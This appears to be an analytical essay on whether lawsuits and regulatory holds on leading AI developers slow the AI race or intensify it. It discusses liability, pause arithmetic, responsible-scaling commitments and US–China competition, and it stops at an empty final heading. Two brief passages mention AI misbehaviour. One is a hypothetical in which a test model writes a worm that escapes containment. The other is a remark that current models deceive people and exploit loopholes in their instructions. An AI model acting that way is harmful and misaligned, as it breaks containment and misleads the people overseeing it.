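# Do lawsuits and regulatory proceedings against leading AI developers slow the AI race or intensify it?

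## What legal friction is, and how it could change a race

Legal and procedural friction is the cost, delay or uncertainty that lawsuits, investigations, approvals and court orders impose on a company. Leading AI developers face a lot of it. Copyright holders sue over training material, privacy regulators open proceedings, people with a stake in the companies fight over who controls them, governments hold back releases, and some plaintiffs want courts to halt development outright. Plaintiffs have filed 105 suits against AI companies over copyright alone, according to a count reported by Lawfare, an outlet for legal and security analysis.

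People disagree about how legal friction affects the pace of AI development. Some think it slows the field and gives researchers time to make the systems safe. Others think it mostly narrows the lead of whichever company is ahead, which makes all the developers hurry more. A third group thinks only a limit on every developer at once would change the pace.

### Racing, leads and who is in front

A frontier developer is a company building models at or near the highest capability of its time. Three American companies, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, clearly qualify at the end of 2026. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) put Google's best public model at 60 points in the first week of November, Anthropic's at 59, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 46. Later that month, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) showed Anthropic and OpenAI tied on another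 index.

Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than "near the top". *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes covering any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

The lead is how far the most capable developer is ahead of the next, measured in capability or in months. In months, it is the time the next developer would need, at its present pace, to match what the leader can do today. This differs from how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level, because the time needed to catch up also depends on the rival's computing power. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), if the leader has stopped and nothing leaks from it, a rival with equal computing power that starts 11.6 months behind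 takes as long to catch up as a rival with a quarter of the computing power that starts 4.9 months behind.

Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power a developer spends on making a model safe before anyone uses it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes in safety research the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. All of this work competes for chips with serving paying customers and training stronger models.

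A developer is racing when it chooses more speed and less safety effort than it would if it had no rivals. The worst case is what *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) and others call a "race to the bottom," in which companies sacrifice safety for the next product. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) criticize the word "race." They point out that the contest between the United States and China has no finish line, and that a leader's discoveries soon leak to its competitors. But they also think a race mentality makes developers test less than normal competition would. That fits the definition used here, which requires rivals who change each other's choices but does not require a finish line.

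### What friction takes from a developer

The most obvious loss is money. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes modern litigation as a grinding process that devours resources. Only an enormous bill would matter to the largest developers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a $50 million settlement by Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had scraped billions of photographs. Anthropic takes in that much about every five and a half hours, at the revenue rate of $81 billion a year that Parekh gives, but the same bill could bankrupt a small company.

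Lawsuits also take staff attention, because engineers can't train models while they search old records or prepare testimony. Lawfare describes copyright suits delayed by disputes over jurisdiction or by slow fact-gathering. Such a case can occupy staff for years without setting a deadline for the developer to do anything.

Losing training data would harm developers more. US law permits some copying without a licence under a doctrine called fair use. If training on copyrighted text is not fair use, the present method of training on enormous bodies of text would probably not remain feasible, according to Lawfare.

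Other friction restricts the release of models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate a model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it once a deadline had passed. Less formal holds already exist. ARI writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

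A dispute over control can take away a developer's freedom to restructure, which matters when the developer has large computing bills to pay. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, while preparing to list its shares. If a court froze the corporate structure of a company with commitments on that scale, it could block the share sale that pays for the chips, and so indirectly affect the development of the company's next model.

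The most drastic measures take away permission to develop. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) finds legal obstacles to two of them, approval regulation and the classification of research. Approval rules may exceed what US agencies can do by rulemaking, and classification has to pass the strict constitutional test for restraining speech in advance. ARI proposes an emergency order that could immediately halt development, internal use or release, and would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A private plaintiff would need an injunction, a court order requiring or forbidding an action, which a judge may issue before trial.

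Some legal friction works without an order from a court or regulator. The R Street Institute argues that under the threat of liability, the smartest strategy is to release only products unlikely to bring a lawsuit. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the same effect more favourably, arguing that liability not only compensates victims afterwards but also makes companies careful beforehand. So a developer that nobody has sued may still have slowed down, and outsiders would have a hard time seeing it.

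These losses lead to two kinds of delay. In a release delay, the public gets a model later, but development inside the company may continue. In a development delay, the capability itself arrives later, even inside the company. Developers use their own models for AI research, so an unreleased model may still be helping to build its successor. ARI wants federal rules to cover internal use as well, arguing that models can reach dangerous capabilities inside a company before the public sees them. A short release delay may not affect development, but a long one can delay it too if the lost revenue would have paid for training.

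### One developer or all of them

Friction is targeted when it falls on one developer or a few but not on their rivals. Almost every lawsuit is targeted, since a plaintiff sues a named defendant. A common rule, by contrast, is a limit that binds every frontier developer at the same time.

*Who Can Say No?* argues that targeted slowing is weak because each company can slow only its own pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the same worry within the industry, where no lab felt able to slow down alone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, similarly finds in a formal model that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

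A measure can cover every leading company without limiting how fast they develop AI. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord that sets no such limit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight. A general rule can also become a targeted one if the government has discretion in applying it. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project) notes that a fixed cap on research computing would affect all frontier companies equally, whereas a regime based on judgments of each company's risk would let a government punish a company it disliked.

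A law's effect on the race also depends on where it applies. A US law could bind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI but not China's Moonshot. It would then act as a common rule among the three US companies, but as targeted friction between the United States and China.

### From a delay to a change in behaviour

Legal friction alters a race only if it delays a model, the delay changes the lead, and that change in turn affects how fast and how safely the leader and its rivals work.

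A developer can often absorb a loss without delaying a launch. It may shift chips from customers to research or drop some tests. If it drops tests, safety effort falls, but the public record shows no delay. A lab's growing stock of chips also limits how much time it loses. In the calibration that Gan uses, a lab that cuts the share of its computing power going to capability research from 50 to 25 percent finishes a development period in 22.1 months instead of 18.

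Even a real delay may not change the lead. A rule that delays every developer by three months can leave their order and the gaps between them unchanged. If the leader has to hold back a release, it may lose customers but keep the same lead in research.

The views differ most on how developers would behave. A leader whose margin has shrunk may feel it no longer has time for long testing, or a developer may use an enforced wait to do safety work it had put off. The little evidence on how position in a race affects behaviour mostly concerns those who are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that lagging participants leaned more towards the option labelled Unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a pattern of play in which the firm behind always races and the firm ahead sometimes pauses. If real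 developers behave in either of these ways, a delay long enough to put the leader behind could matter far more than one that only shortens its lead.

### The arithmetic of a hold

Suppose the leading developer is about to finish a model that its nearest rival will match in six months. A court or agency then pauses the leader's development, while the rival continues at its usual pace.

| Length of the hold | How far the frontier moves back | Position afterwards |
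|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | Leader ahead by 4 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | Level |
| 9 months | 6 months | Former leader behind by 3 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | Former leader behind by 6 months |

A two-month hold delays the capability by two months and cuts the lead from six months to four. During a nine-month hold, the rival reaches the capability first, in month six, and the remaining three months only push the former leader further behind. In general, if the lead is *L* months and the hold lasts *h* months, the frontier is delayed by whichever is smaller, and the leader keeps a lead of *L* − *h*, where a negative number means that the rival has passed it. Targeted friction can therefore delay the frontier by at most the length of the lead. If it holds up several developers at once, the limit is the lead over the nearest rival still free to work.

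This is a severe limit at the end of 2026. Google and Anthropic are one point apart in public rankings, so stopping only one of them would probably delay frontier progress very little, unless one has a much stronger model in private. Stopping all American developers would cause a longer delay, since the AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at about four to eight months.

The limit loosens if rivals depend on the leader's work. They may copy its published methods or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the rival in the example moves at only half speed once the leader stops producing anything new to learn from. It then makes four and a half months of progress in nine months. The leader is still ahead when the hold ends, so the hold has delayed the frontier by the full nine months. AI Futures Project thinks something like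 this is true of China. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which is well over the current lead. If a hold applies only to release, rivals can't learn from the new model's outputs, but they can still learn from those of older models.

The table also assumes that the rival's pace stays fixed, but a rival may respond. If it sees an opening and speeds up, the frontier is delayed by less than the table shows, and if it sustains the faster pace, later models could even arrive earlier. If it fears being the next defendant and slows down, the frontier could be delayed by more than the leader's original lead.

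### What would count as a measured delay

Showing that legal friction delayed an AI model requires the date of the obligation, the date of the release, and a defensible estimate of when the release would have come without the obligation. The estimate is the hard part. Gan's model of deadlines uses an equation to calculate a "full-speed date" for every milestone and measures delay from that date, but nobody has such an equation for a real company.

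A developer's earlier schedule can be used to estimate the delay. Suppose a developer tells customers in February to expect a model on 15 March, an agency orders a review on 1 March, and the model comes out on 15 May. Two months is then a fair estimate of the delay caused by the order, provided nothing else held the model up. A schedule written before the order is much better evidence than an explanation written after it, since a company may have reasons to blame the regulator or to reassure its investors. If the same model came out on time in a country where the order did not apply, that is further evidence that the order caused the delay, though this comparison can only reveal a release delay. Measuring a development delay requires knowing when the capability first existed inside the company, which outsiders seldom know.

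Even a rule with a deadline does not show how long a release would actually be delayed. Under the pre-release evaluation that the Institute for Security and Technology discusses, the deadline would cap the wait, but there could be no delay if the evaluators finished while the developer was still preparing its launch. Informal holds are harder to measure, because without a published order there may be no date to count from. If a release slips in such cases, the developer may be waiting for an official, for more chips or for a fix to a failed safety test, and outsiders cannot tell which from the release date alone.

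## The case that friction slows development and buys time

Some campaigners sue AI companies to slow them down. Legal scholars who write about liability mostly want companies to be more careful, which often takes time. Both groups have support from some people who reject the idea that a country must give up regulation to win an AI race. Their combined case is that legal friction delays dangerous systems and gives safety research a chance to catch up.

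### Why campaigners turn to existing law

*Legal assistance for victims of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a charity to help people sue when a chatbot has harmed them. The hope is that such cases would also "scare away investors". In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident describes asking a federal court to bar the company's products from the state until OpenAI could demonstrate the safety measures it had itself called for. Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that in November 2026 a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop five leading companies from developing any new models. Other campaigners want precedents more than a halt. The Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* describes the suits the center helped launch against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google as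 a way to shape how the law governs AI.

New AI laws have been hard to pass. According to the AI Now Institute, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill requiring documentation and reviews from the largest developers, after much of the industry and eight Democratic members of Congress opposed it. The European Union scrapped its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI products.

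People can sue AI developers without waiting for a legislature to pass a new law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully harmed them, already applies to AI developers because it imposes a general duty on everyone to take reasonable care. They also think companies would find it harder to sway many courts in many states than a single agency.

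Plaintiffs can sue several companies at once and try other countries if American law is unhelpful. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post, examines whether laws against reckless endangerment and public nuisance already forbid building AI that could kill many people. It concludes that the legal bar in the United States seems high, because American law leaves little room for speculation about what might kill people, and suggests looking at Canada.

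But people who want faster AI can use the courts too. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. If the suit succeeds, companies will have a reason to avoid the joint restraint that many campaigners want.

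### Damages and careless speed

According to the deterrence argument, a developer that expects to pay for harm caused by its carelessness will take precautions that cost less than the damages they are likely to save it.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $1 billion by skipping some tests and launching two months early. Skipping them would raise the chance of a major accident from 1 to 3 percent, and the developer would owe $100 billion in damages if the accident happened. Its expected damages would rise by 2 percent of $100 billion, or $2 billion, so even a company interested only in profit would run the tests.

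The effect of a lawsuit depends partly on the legal standard. A developer pays for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Courts reserve one form of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, though judges rarely add new activities to the list.

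Negligence law can spread caution from one company to another. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so once most developers run a certain test, the rest take a legal risk by skipping it. A suit against one company could therefore change what its rivals do.

The argument's weakness is that a company can't lose more than it has. If the developer in the example could pay only $40 billion, its expected bill would rise by just $800 million, and launching early would be profitable again. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) discusses this "judgment-proof" problem among start-ups that sell AI legal services, citing Shavell's argument that parties disregard any liability beyond their assets. Frontier developers are far richer, but no company could pay for the catastrophes that worry campaigners most. Insurance may weaken the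 incentive further. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers expect existing policies, held by developers and by other businesses, to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by charging careless developers more, if they can identify them.

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that liability has limits. They would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, and they recommend tort law first as a stopgap and then as a supplement to regulation. Their argument is also about making developers more careful, which does not always slow them down. A developer that could finish the same tests in a week by assigning more staff and chips would have no legal reason to wait two months.

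### Investors and partners

Legal uncertainty might slow development before any court awards damages. An investor who can't predict whether a company will lose its training data or face a huge judgment will want a higher return or invest less. Businesses may hesitate to build a model into their products if they could become defendants themselves. The developer then has less money for chips, and its next model arrives later. *Legal assistance for victims of AI* relies on this mechanism but expresses uncertainty about whether it would make a big difference.

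There is little sign of a slowdown at the frontier. Copyright suits did not stop Anthropic from making enormous computing agreements. It might have committed even more without the suits, but its spending does not suggest a shortage of capital.

The R Street Institute argues that heavy litigation would drive small companies out of the market, because only the largest firms could afford the lawyers and settlements. The forum post counts scaring away new companies as a benefit. Fewer competitors might mean less racing in the long run, but the companies left would be the ones already building the most capable models.

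### Internal evidence

Through discovery, each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Suppose a safety team warns in a memo that a model could help criminals break into hospitals. The company releases the model anyway, and an attack follows. The hospital's lawyers may obtain the memo. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts have long admitted such internal reports as evidence that a company knew of a risk or could have foreseen it. The article also argues that a developer with safety logs has a duty to act on them. It compares this to the duty of tugboat operators to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of industry custom.

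A manager who expects a jury to read an internal memo about a product's problem has a strong reason to fix the problem before release. Disclosure can also affect people outside the case. Lawsuits against tobacco companies made millions of pages of internal documents public. *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) reports that lawyers are now using the tobacco strategy against chatbot makers, and that Florida's suit against OpenAI is the boldest example.

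Companies may respond by writing less down. One reader of the forum post warned that punishing companies for what they do in public would make AI research more closed. Negligence law partly deters companies from keeping fewer records, because plaintiffs can cite a developer's failure to carry out risk assessments that its competitors do. It does less to stop staff from wording their warnings vaguely.

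### Slowing the leader to slow the field

Friction that targets the leading developer could slow the whole field if other developers depend on the leader. The leader does the hard work of finding out what is possible, and its rivals learn from the results. If the leader slows down, its rivals soon have less to copy and must explore more themselves.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) contains much of the material for this argument but does not draw its conclusion. It describes how knowledge spreads through researchers who change jobs and through open releases, which made up about 66 percent of new foundation models in 2023. It also quotes Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's remark that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up to it.

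The size of the effect depends on how fast rivals can move without the leader's work. If they keep a fraction *s* of their usual pace, slowing a leader that is *L* months ahead can delay the frontier by at most *L*/*s* months. With a six-month lead, the maximum delay is six months if rivals keep their full pace and two years if they slow to a quarter of it. The AI Futures Project has estimated the American lead and how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted. Those estimates imply that China would move at between one third and two thirds of its normal pace.

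Dependence matters much less when the leaders are nearly tied, as Google and Anthropic are. If the second company is half a month behind, halving its pace raises the limit from half a month to only a month. In that case, the argument works only if "the leader" means the whole group at the front.

### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

Someone who fears losing the race to China may think a delay is unwise even if it works. Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri argues that this belief holds only if the lead lasts, rules slow development substantially, and arriving first actually improves security.

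Abiri cites a popular leaderboard on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power at the time. If the lead disappears that quickly, a country loses little by trading part of it for safety. This evidence is dated, though. Moonshot's best model was well behind Google's in the November 2026 ranking, which uses a different scale, and that gap doesn't look likely to close soon.

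Abiri argues that good rules need not slow companies much. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, which Abiri credits to fixed timetables, clear standards of evidence and enough resources for the reviewers. Rules that barely delay development would do little to buy time. But Abiri also says development can be faster under clear rules made in advance than under sporadic, unpredictable enforcement, and lawsuits are usually closer to that kind of enforcement. Abiri's reasoning therefore supports the claim that lawsuits slow companies down, while giving reasons to prefer clear rules instead.

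The security argument is the most useful one for people who want delay. Abiri expects the winner of an unregulated race to lose control of its technology through leaks and copying, which would soon give its adversaries the same dangerous capabilities. No one could withdraw a highly capable system that pursued the wrong goals, either. If Abiri is right, arriving first with an unsafe system is worth much less than supporters of racing assume, and losing a few months matters less.

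### What the case depends on

Legal action must delay the development of new models to slow the race, but many suits concern only products already in use. The Hawaii suit, for example, would have left OpenAI free to train any model. Tort cases also often take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, by which time the model at issue will be obsolete.

Van der Merwe and colleagues reply with a hypothetical in which an unreleased model causes harm. Researchers testing the model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The developer may be liable for carelessness during development. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the threat of a long lawsuit can change a company's behaviour well before judgment. Liability can therefore affect work inside the company, but the company would probably respond by improving containment,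 which may take little time. An injunction against training would delay development much more directly.

The case also requires that rivals don't overtake the company being slowed, since a lawsuit that stops one developer may only let another take the lead. Campaigners can answer that plaintiffs may sue all the leading American companies together, and that a ruling against one is a warning to others using the same methods. Abiri adds that Chinese developers face friction of their own. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months during a security assessment by regulators. But Abiri also reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, so it now seems to slow them little. The campaigners' answer is therefore much stronger for competition among American companies than for competition with China. There, they have to argue that Chinese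 developers depend on American work, or rely on Abiri's doubts about the value of being first.

Finally, the extra months help only if someone uses them for safety work. Some researchers argue that they need the newest models to learn how such systems fail, so halting development would also slow safety research. Abiri replies that the field lacks understanding more than access, because existing models already deceive people and exploit loopholes in their instructions, and researchers with full access still struggle to fix this.

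Abiri cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as an example of a pause put to good use. Biologists had voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, and they used the time to assess the risks and agree on levels of containment. Decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. A company forced to stop by a court may instead spend the time on its appeal. Swenson notes, however, that several AI chief executives have supported slowing down so that safety measures can catch up, which gives some reason for hope. A court could also require safety work before lifting a hold. The Hawaii plaintiff asked for a ban that would last until OpenAI demonstrated its safety measures, which would have given the company a reason to do that work quickly.

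## The case that friction on leaders narrows their lead and worsens racing

When a lawsuit delays one AI developer, its rivals have time to catch up. Critics of legal friction worry about this for two reasons. They argue that suits and rules that burden American companies let Chinese companies gain ground. They also argue that a narrower lead is bad for safety, because the leading developer, American or not, can risk stopping to fix its models only while no rival is close behind.

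A delay can narrow one company's lead without narrowing the US lead over China. If a lawsuit holds up OpenAI while Google keeps going, OpenAI has less time for caution, but the United States may lose no ground to China. A US law that delays every American developer equally does lose ground to China, but it leaves OpenAI's lead over Google unchanged.

### The national version

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Don't Let Copyright Kill American AI* (2024) calls the copyright suits an existential threat to the American position in AI. The think tank calculates that the New York Times suit against OpenAI and Microsoft could cost more than $2.4 trillion if a judge took the harshest view of damages. It puts Nvidia's potential damages at about $29.5 billion, or $150,000 for each of the 196,640 books in a collection the company used. Some plaintiffs also want courts to order developers to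 destroy training data and models trained on it.

The commentary argues that Chinese companies worry less about access to data and benefit from their government's data gathering. It adds that Japan, Israel and other countries have adopted friendlier copyright rules to attract researchers and investment. But it does not estimate how many people or how much money would move, or how much ground China would gain.

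American officials and their advisers make the same argument about regulation in general. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who is influential in national security circles, has said that China "is not busy stopping things because of regulation".

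Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* includes Schmidt's remark alongside older ones. When Congress was considering privacy rules, Mark Zuckerberg warned it about falling behind China, and a trade association whose members included Google and Amazon made a similar argument against antitrust bills. The argument could still be right about AI, but companies have used it against such different laws that their use of it here is weak evidence that it is.

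### A lead as a budget for safety

The central idea in the safety version of this argument is what Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls "burning a lead". A developer far enough ahead slows down unilaterally and spends the time on safety without falling behind. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes this from dropping out of the race, which means slowing down even if rivals overtake the developer. A developer that drops out can still publish safety research, but the remaining companies may keep building dangerous models.

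Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. He wanted to keep that option for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. A lawsuit instead uses up the lead on the court's schedule, possibly years too early. Gan's work on development deadlines gives some support to saving the lead, since safety research done later may be more productive. Gan also identifies a risk in waiting, because a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of a safety limit.

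Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a promise to delay that depends on the company's lead over competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. "Highly capable" covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

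A lawsuit that ended such a lead would therefore release Anthropic from this promise to wait. With Google and OpenAI so close in the public rankings, the promise would probably do little to constrain Anthropic today, even if one of its models met the definition. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, so losing the lead would not automatically end its caution.

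The same policy explains why Anthropic won't promise to pause even if others continue. If one developer stopped while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. *We're not ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports a worldwide pause now but expresses less confidence that a "partial pause" would be good. A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, another post on the forum, argues that a halt by one company or country would probably not fix the wider race.

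These writers discuss voluntary pauses. A court-ordered halt could put a careful developer in the same position, but a suit might instead slow a careless developer that was setting the dangerous pace.

Some people hold both versions at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that worrying about a race and supporting limits on chip exports "aren't really opposed", because the concern was about the United States and China being equally matched. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. On this view, the American lead over China allows the United States to be more cautious at home.

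### From lost months to harder racing

Friction worsens racing only if developers respond to lost time by cutting safety work. Testing is an obvious place to cut because it comes late and customers can't easily see what is missing. Suppose a developer is five months ahead of its rival and plans three months of tests, but a lawsuit delays its engineers by four months. If it still runs all the tests, it will launch two months after a rival that skips them. To launch at the same time, it would have to cut its tests to one month.

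The effect on testing depends heavily on the type of friction. If a government holds back a finished model for four months, the developer can complete all three months of tests while it waits. A lawsuit that takes engineers away or forces a developer to rebuild its training data puts much more pressure on it to cut testing. Fear of a negligence suit gives developers a reason to test more.

If lawsuits visibly slow the leader, the companies behind it may also try harder to catch up, and one that had given up might start spending again. A follower can gain more from a better model than the leader can, because overtaking the leader can win it new customers, while the leader mostly keeps the customers it already has.

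A copyright loss for OpenAI might instead lead investors to leave the field rather than back its rivals. The Foundation for American Innovation expects even one defeat in court to encourage further suits against AI developers. If so, the loss would raise the legal risk for every American company that trains in the same way. Investors could infer much less about the rest of the industry from a dispute over who controls OpenAI, so that kind of case seems more likely to help competitors.

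Like the R Street Institute, the think tank expects legal costs to hurt small companies most, which would put the leaders further ahead of other American firms. Its argument that friction narrows their lead therefore depends mainly on foreign developers catching up.

The movement of people and money is harder to judge. A court loss could make Japan a more attractive place to train models, but an American company that trained a model there would still own it. The United States would lose ground only if people who can build frontier models left for foreign companies, or if investors followed them. In 2023 talent was moving in America's favour. Navigating AI Risks quoted the analyst Paul Scharre as saying that over half of China's best undergraduates studying AI came to America for graduate school, and that more than 90 percent of Chinese undergraduates who took a PhD there stayed. Copyright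 law would have to outweigh many other reasons to stay, though those figures are now old.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

A developer can keep buying chips while its training is halted. Suppose its next model would take twelve months to train on its current chips, and a data centre opening in a year will double their number. Without an interruption, the developer finishes in month 12. If a court halts training for that whole year, the developer restarts with twice as many chips, needs only six months and finishes in month 18, so the year-long halt delays the model by six months.

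Once work resumes, the developer makes the same progress in half the time. Testers and the public then have less time to react as the model's abilities grow. Critics of pauses call this stored-up potential an "overhang", and Carlsmith lists the harm it could do to an unprepared society among the possible downsides of restraint. The example exaggerates the effect, since doubling the chips would probably not double the speed of research.

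Gan's model of competing labs includes the same effect. A lab that slows down or pauses reaches each later level of capability with more computing power. But the pause can still make development safer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, which uses the same underlying model, safety research can continue while capability research stops, and the knowledge it produces protects every later AI model. A lab at full speed gives half its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety, so moving a tenth of the idle half to safety during a pause would double the computing power for safety research.

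The build-up of chips also weakens the claim that a pause destroys a lead. In the example, a twelve-month halt costs the developer only six months against a rival moving at a steady pace. Critics can't consistently claim that the developer loses a full year and that its progress will speed up afterwards. If the halt cuts off the revenue that pays for new chips, the developer may lose the full year, but it won't have extra computing power when it restarts.

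Better algorithms give rivals another way to catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. This is a serious problem for a long national pause, but it matters less for lawsuits, which rarely halt a company's development work for that long.

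### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

A bigger lead makes AI safer only if the company holding it uses it for safety. The company could instead try to extend its lead or assign its researchers to new products. That possibility is hard to dismiss because, according to Quartz's summary of an essay by Amodei, the rewards of AI are so large that nobody can trust the people inside the race to slow it down.

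Anthropic's record gives reasons both to trust the company and to doubt it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not weaken any existing protections, but describes its authors' first reaction to the change as "rather negative".

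The episode supports the claim that close rivals make a developer less willing to promise restraint. It also shows how easily a company can withdraw such a promise. The newer commitment to delay while in the lead is voluntary too, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is still significant. People who want to protect a leader from lawsuits are asking the public to accept weaker legal accountability now in return for caution that the leader may never exercise.

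Rendall and colleagues raise the same problem about the United States as a whole. In reply to Aschenbrenner, they argue that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligent AI would pursue the goals its makers intended. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligent AI could empower a dictator at home, and that China might attack before the United States could secure that monopoly.

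Each developer can tell itself that it is the careful one and must stay in front. Carlsmith points out that if they all race to gain a lead they can later use to work on safety, none of them may end up with much of a lead. A suit against the leader would be harmful if the leader really was more careful than its rivals, but could help if a more careful company was in second place.

### Whether China is running the same race

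Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* tries to estimate how much friction would affect the race between the two countries. It considers rules that require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. It estimates that testing would add about $25 million to a training run costing at least $25 billion, or about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies suggested 1 percent after including staff time and delay, and the post adds another 1 percent for future rules.

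By the post's estimate, America's tenfold advantage over China in computing power was worth one to two years of lead. Adding 2 percent to costs would reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8. If equal percentage changes in computing power are worth equal amounts of time, that would shorten the lead by less than a week.

This is a strong reply to officials who oppose modest safety rules, but a much weaker one to the Foundation for American Innovation. The post's definition of safety explicitly excludes intellectual property, and an order to destroy training data could cost far more than 2 percent. A government hold could also last months while adding little to the cost of training. According to the post, rules on schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI are a bigger concern, because China hopes to win by putting slightly weaker models to better use.

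The post also points out an inconsistency among opponents of safety rules. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has opposed such rules while working to loosen restrictions on chip exports. According to a calculation the post cites, allowing advanced chip sales to China would cut the American advantage from 10–30 times to about two times. That would damage the lead far more than any safety rule the post considers.

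Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing in the sense the argument requires. They see no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep acting as though it already is. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the aggressive American approach risks conflict and could undo progress towards global safety rules.

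Anyone who assumes that China will race whatever the United States does has largely assumed that the United States should race too. In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that is sure its rival will rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival would hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent.

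This objection only partly answers the national version, because Chinese companies could gain from American delays by continuing to improve their models, even without aiming for superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit that restraint could help authoritarian governments gain lasting power. But Chinese developers have legal burdens too, as Baidu's wait to release ERNIE Bot showed. Navigating AI Risks notes that a 2022 regulation made companies submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms, and that a regulatory overhaul in 2021 reduced the value of China's technology companies by about $1 trillion. A fair comparison would include the burdens on both sides, but the Foundation for American Innovation counts only the American ones.

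## The case that only rules binding every developer change the pace

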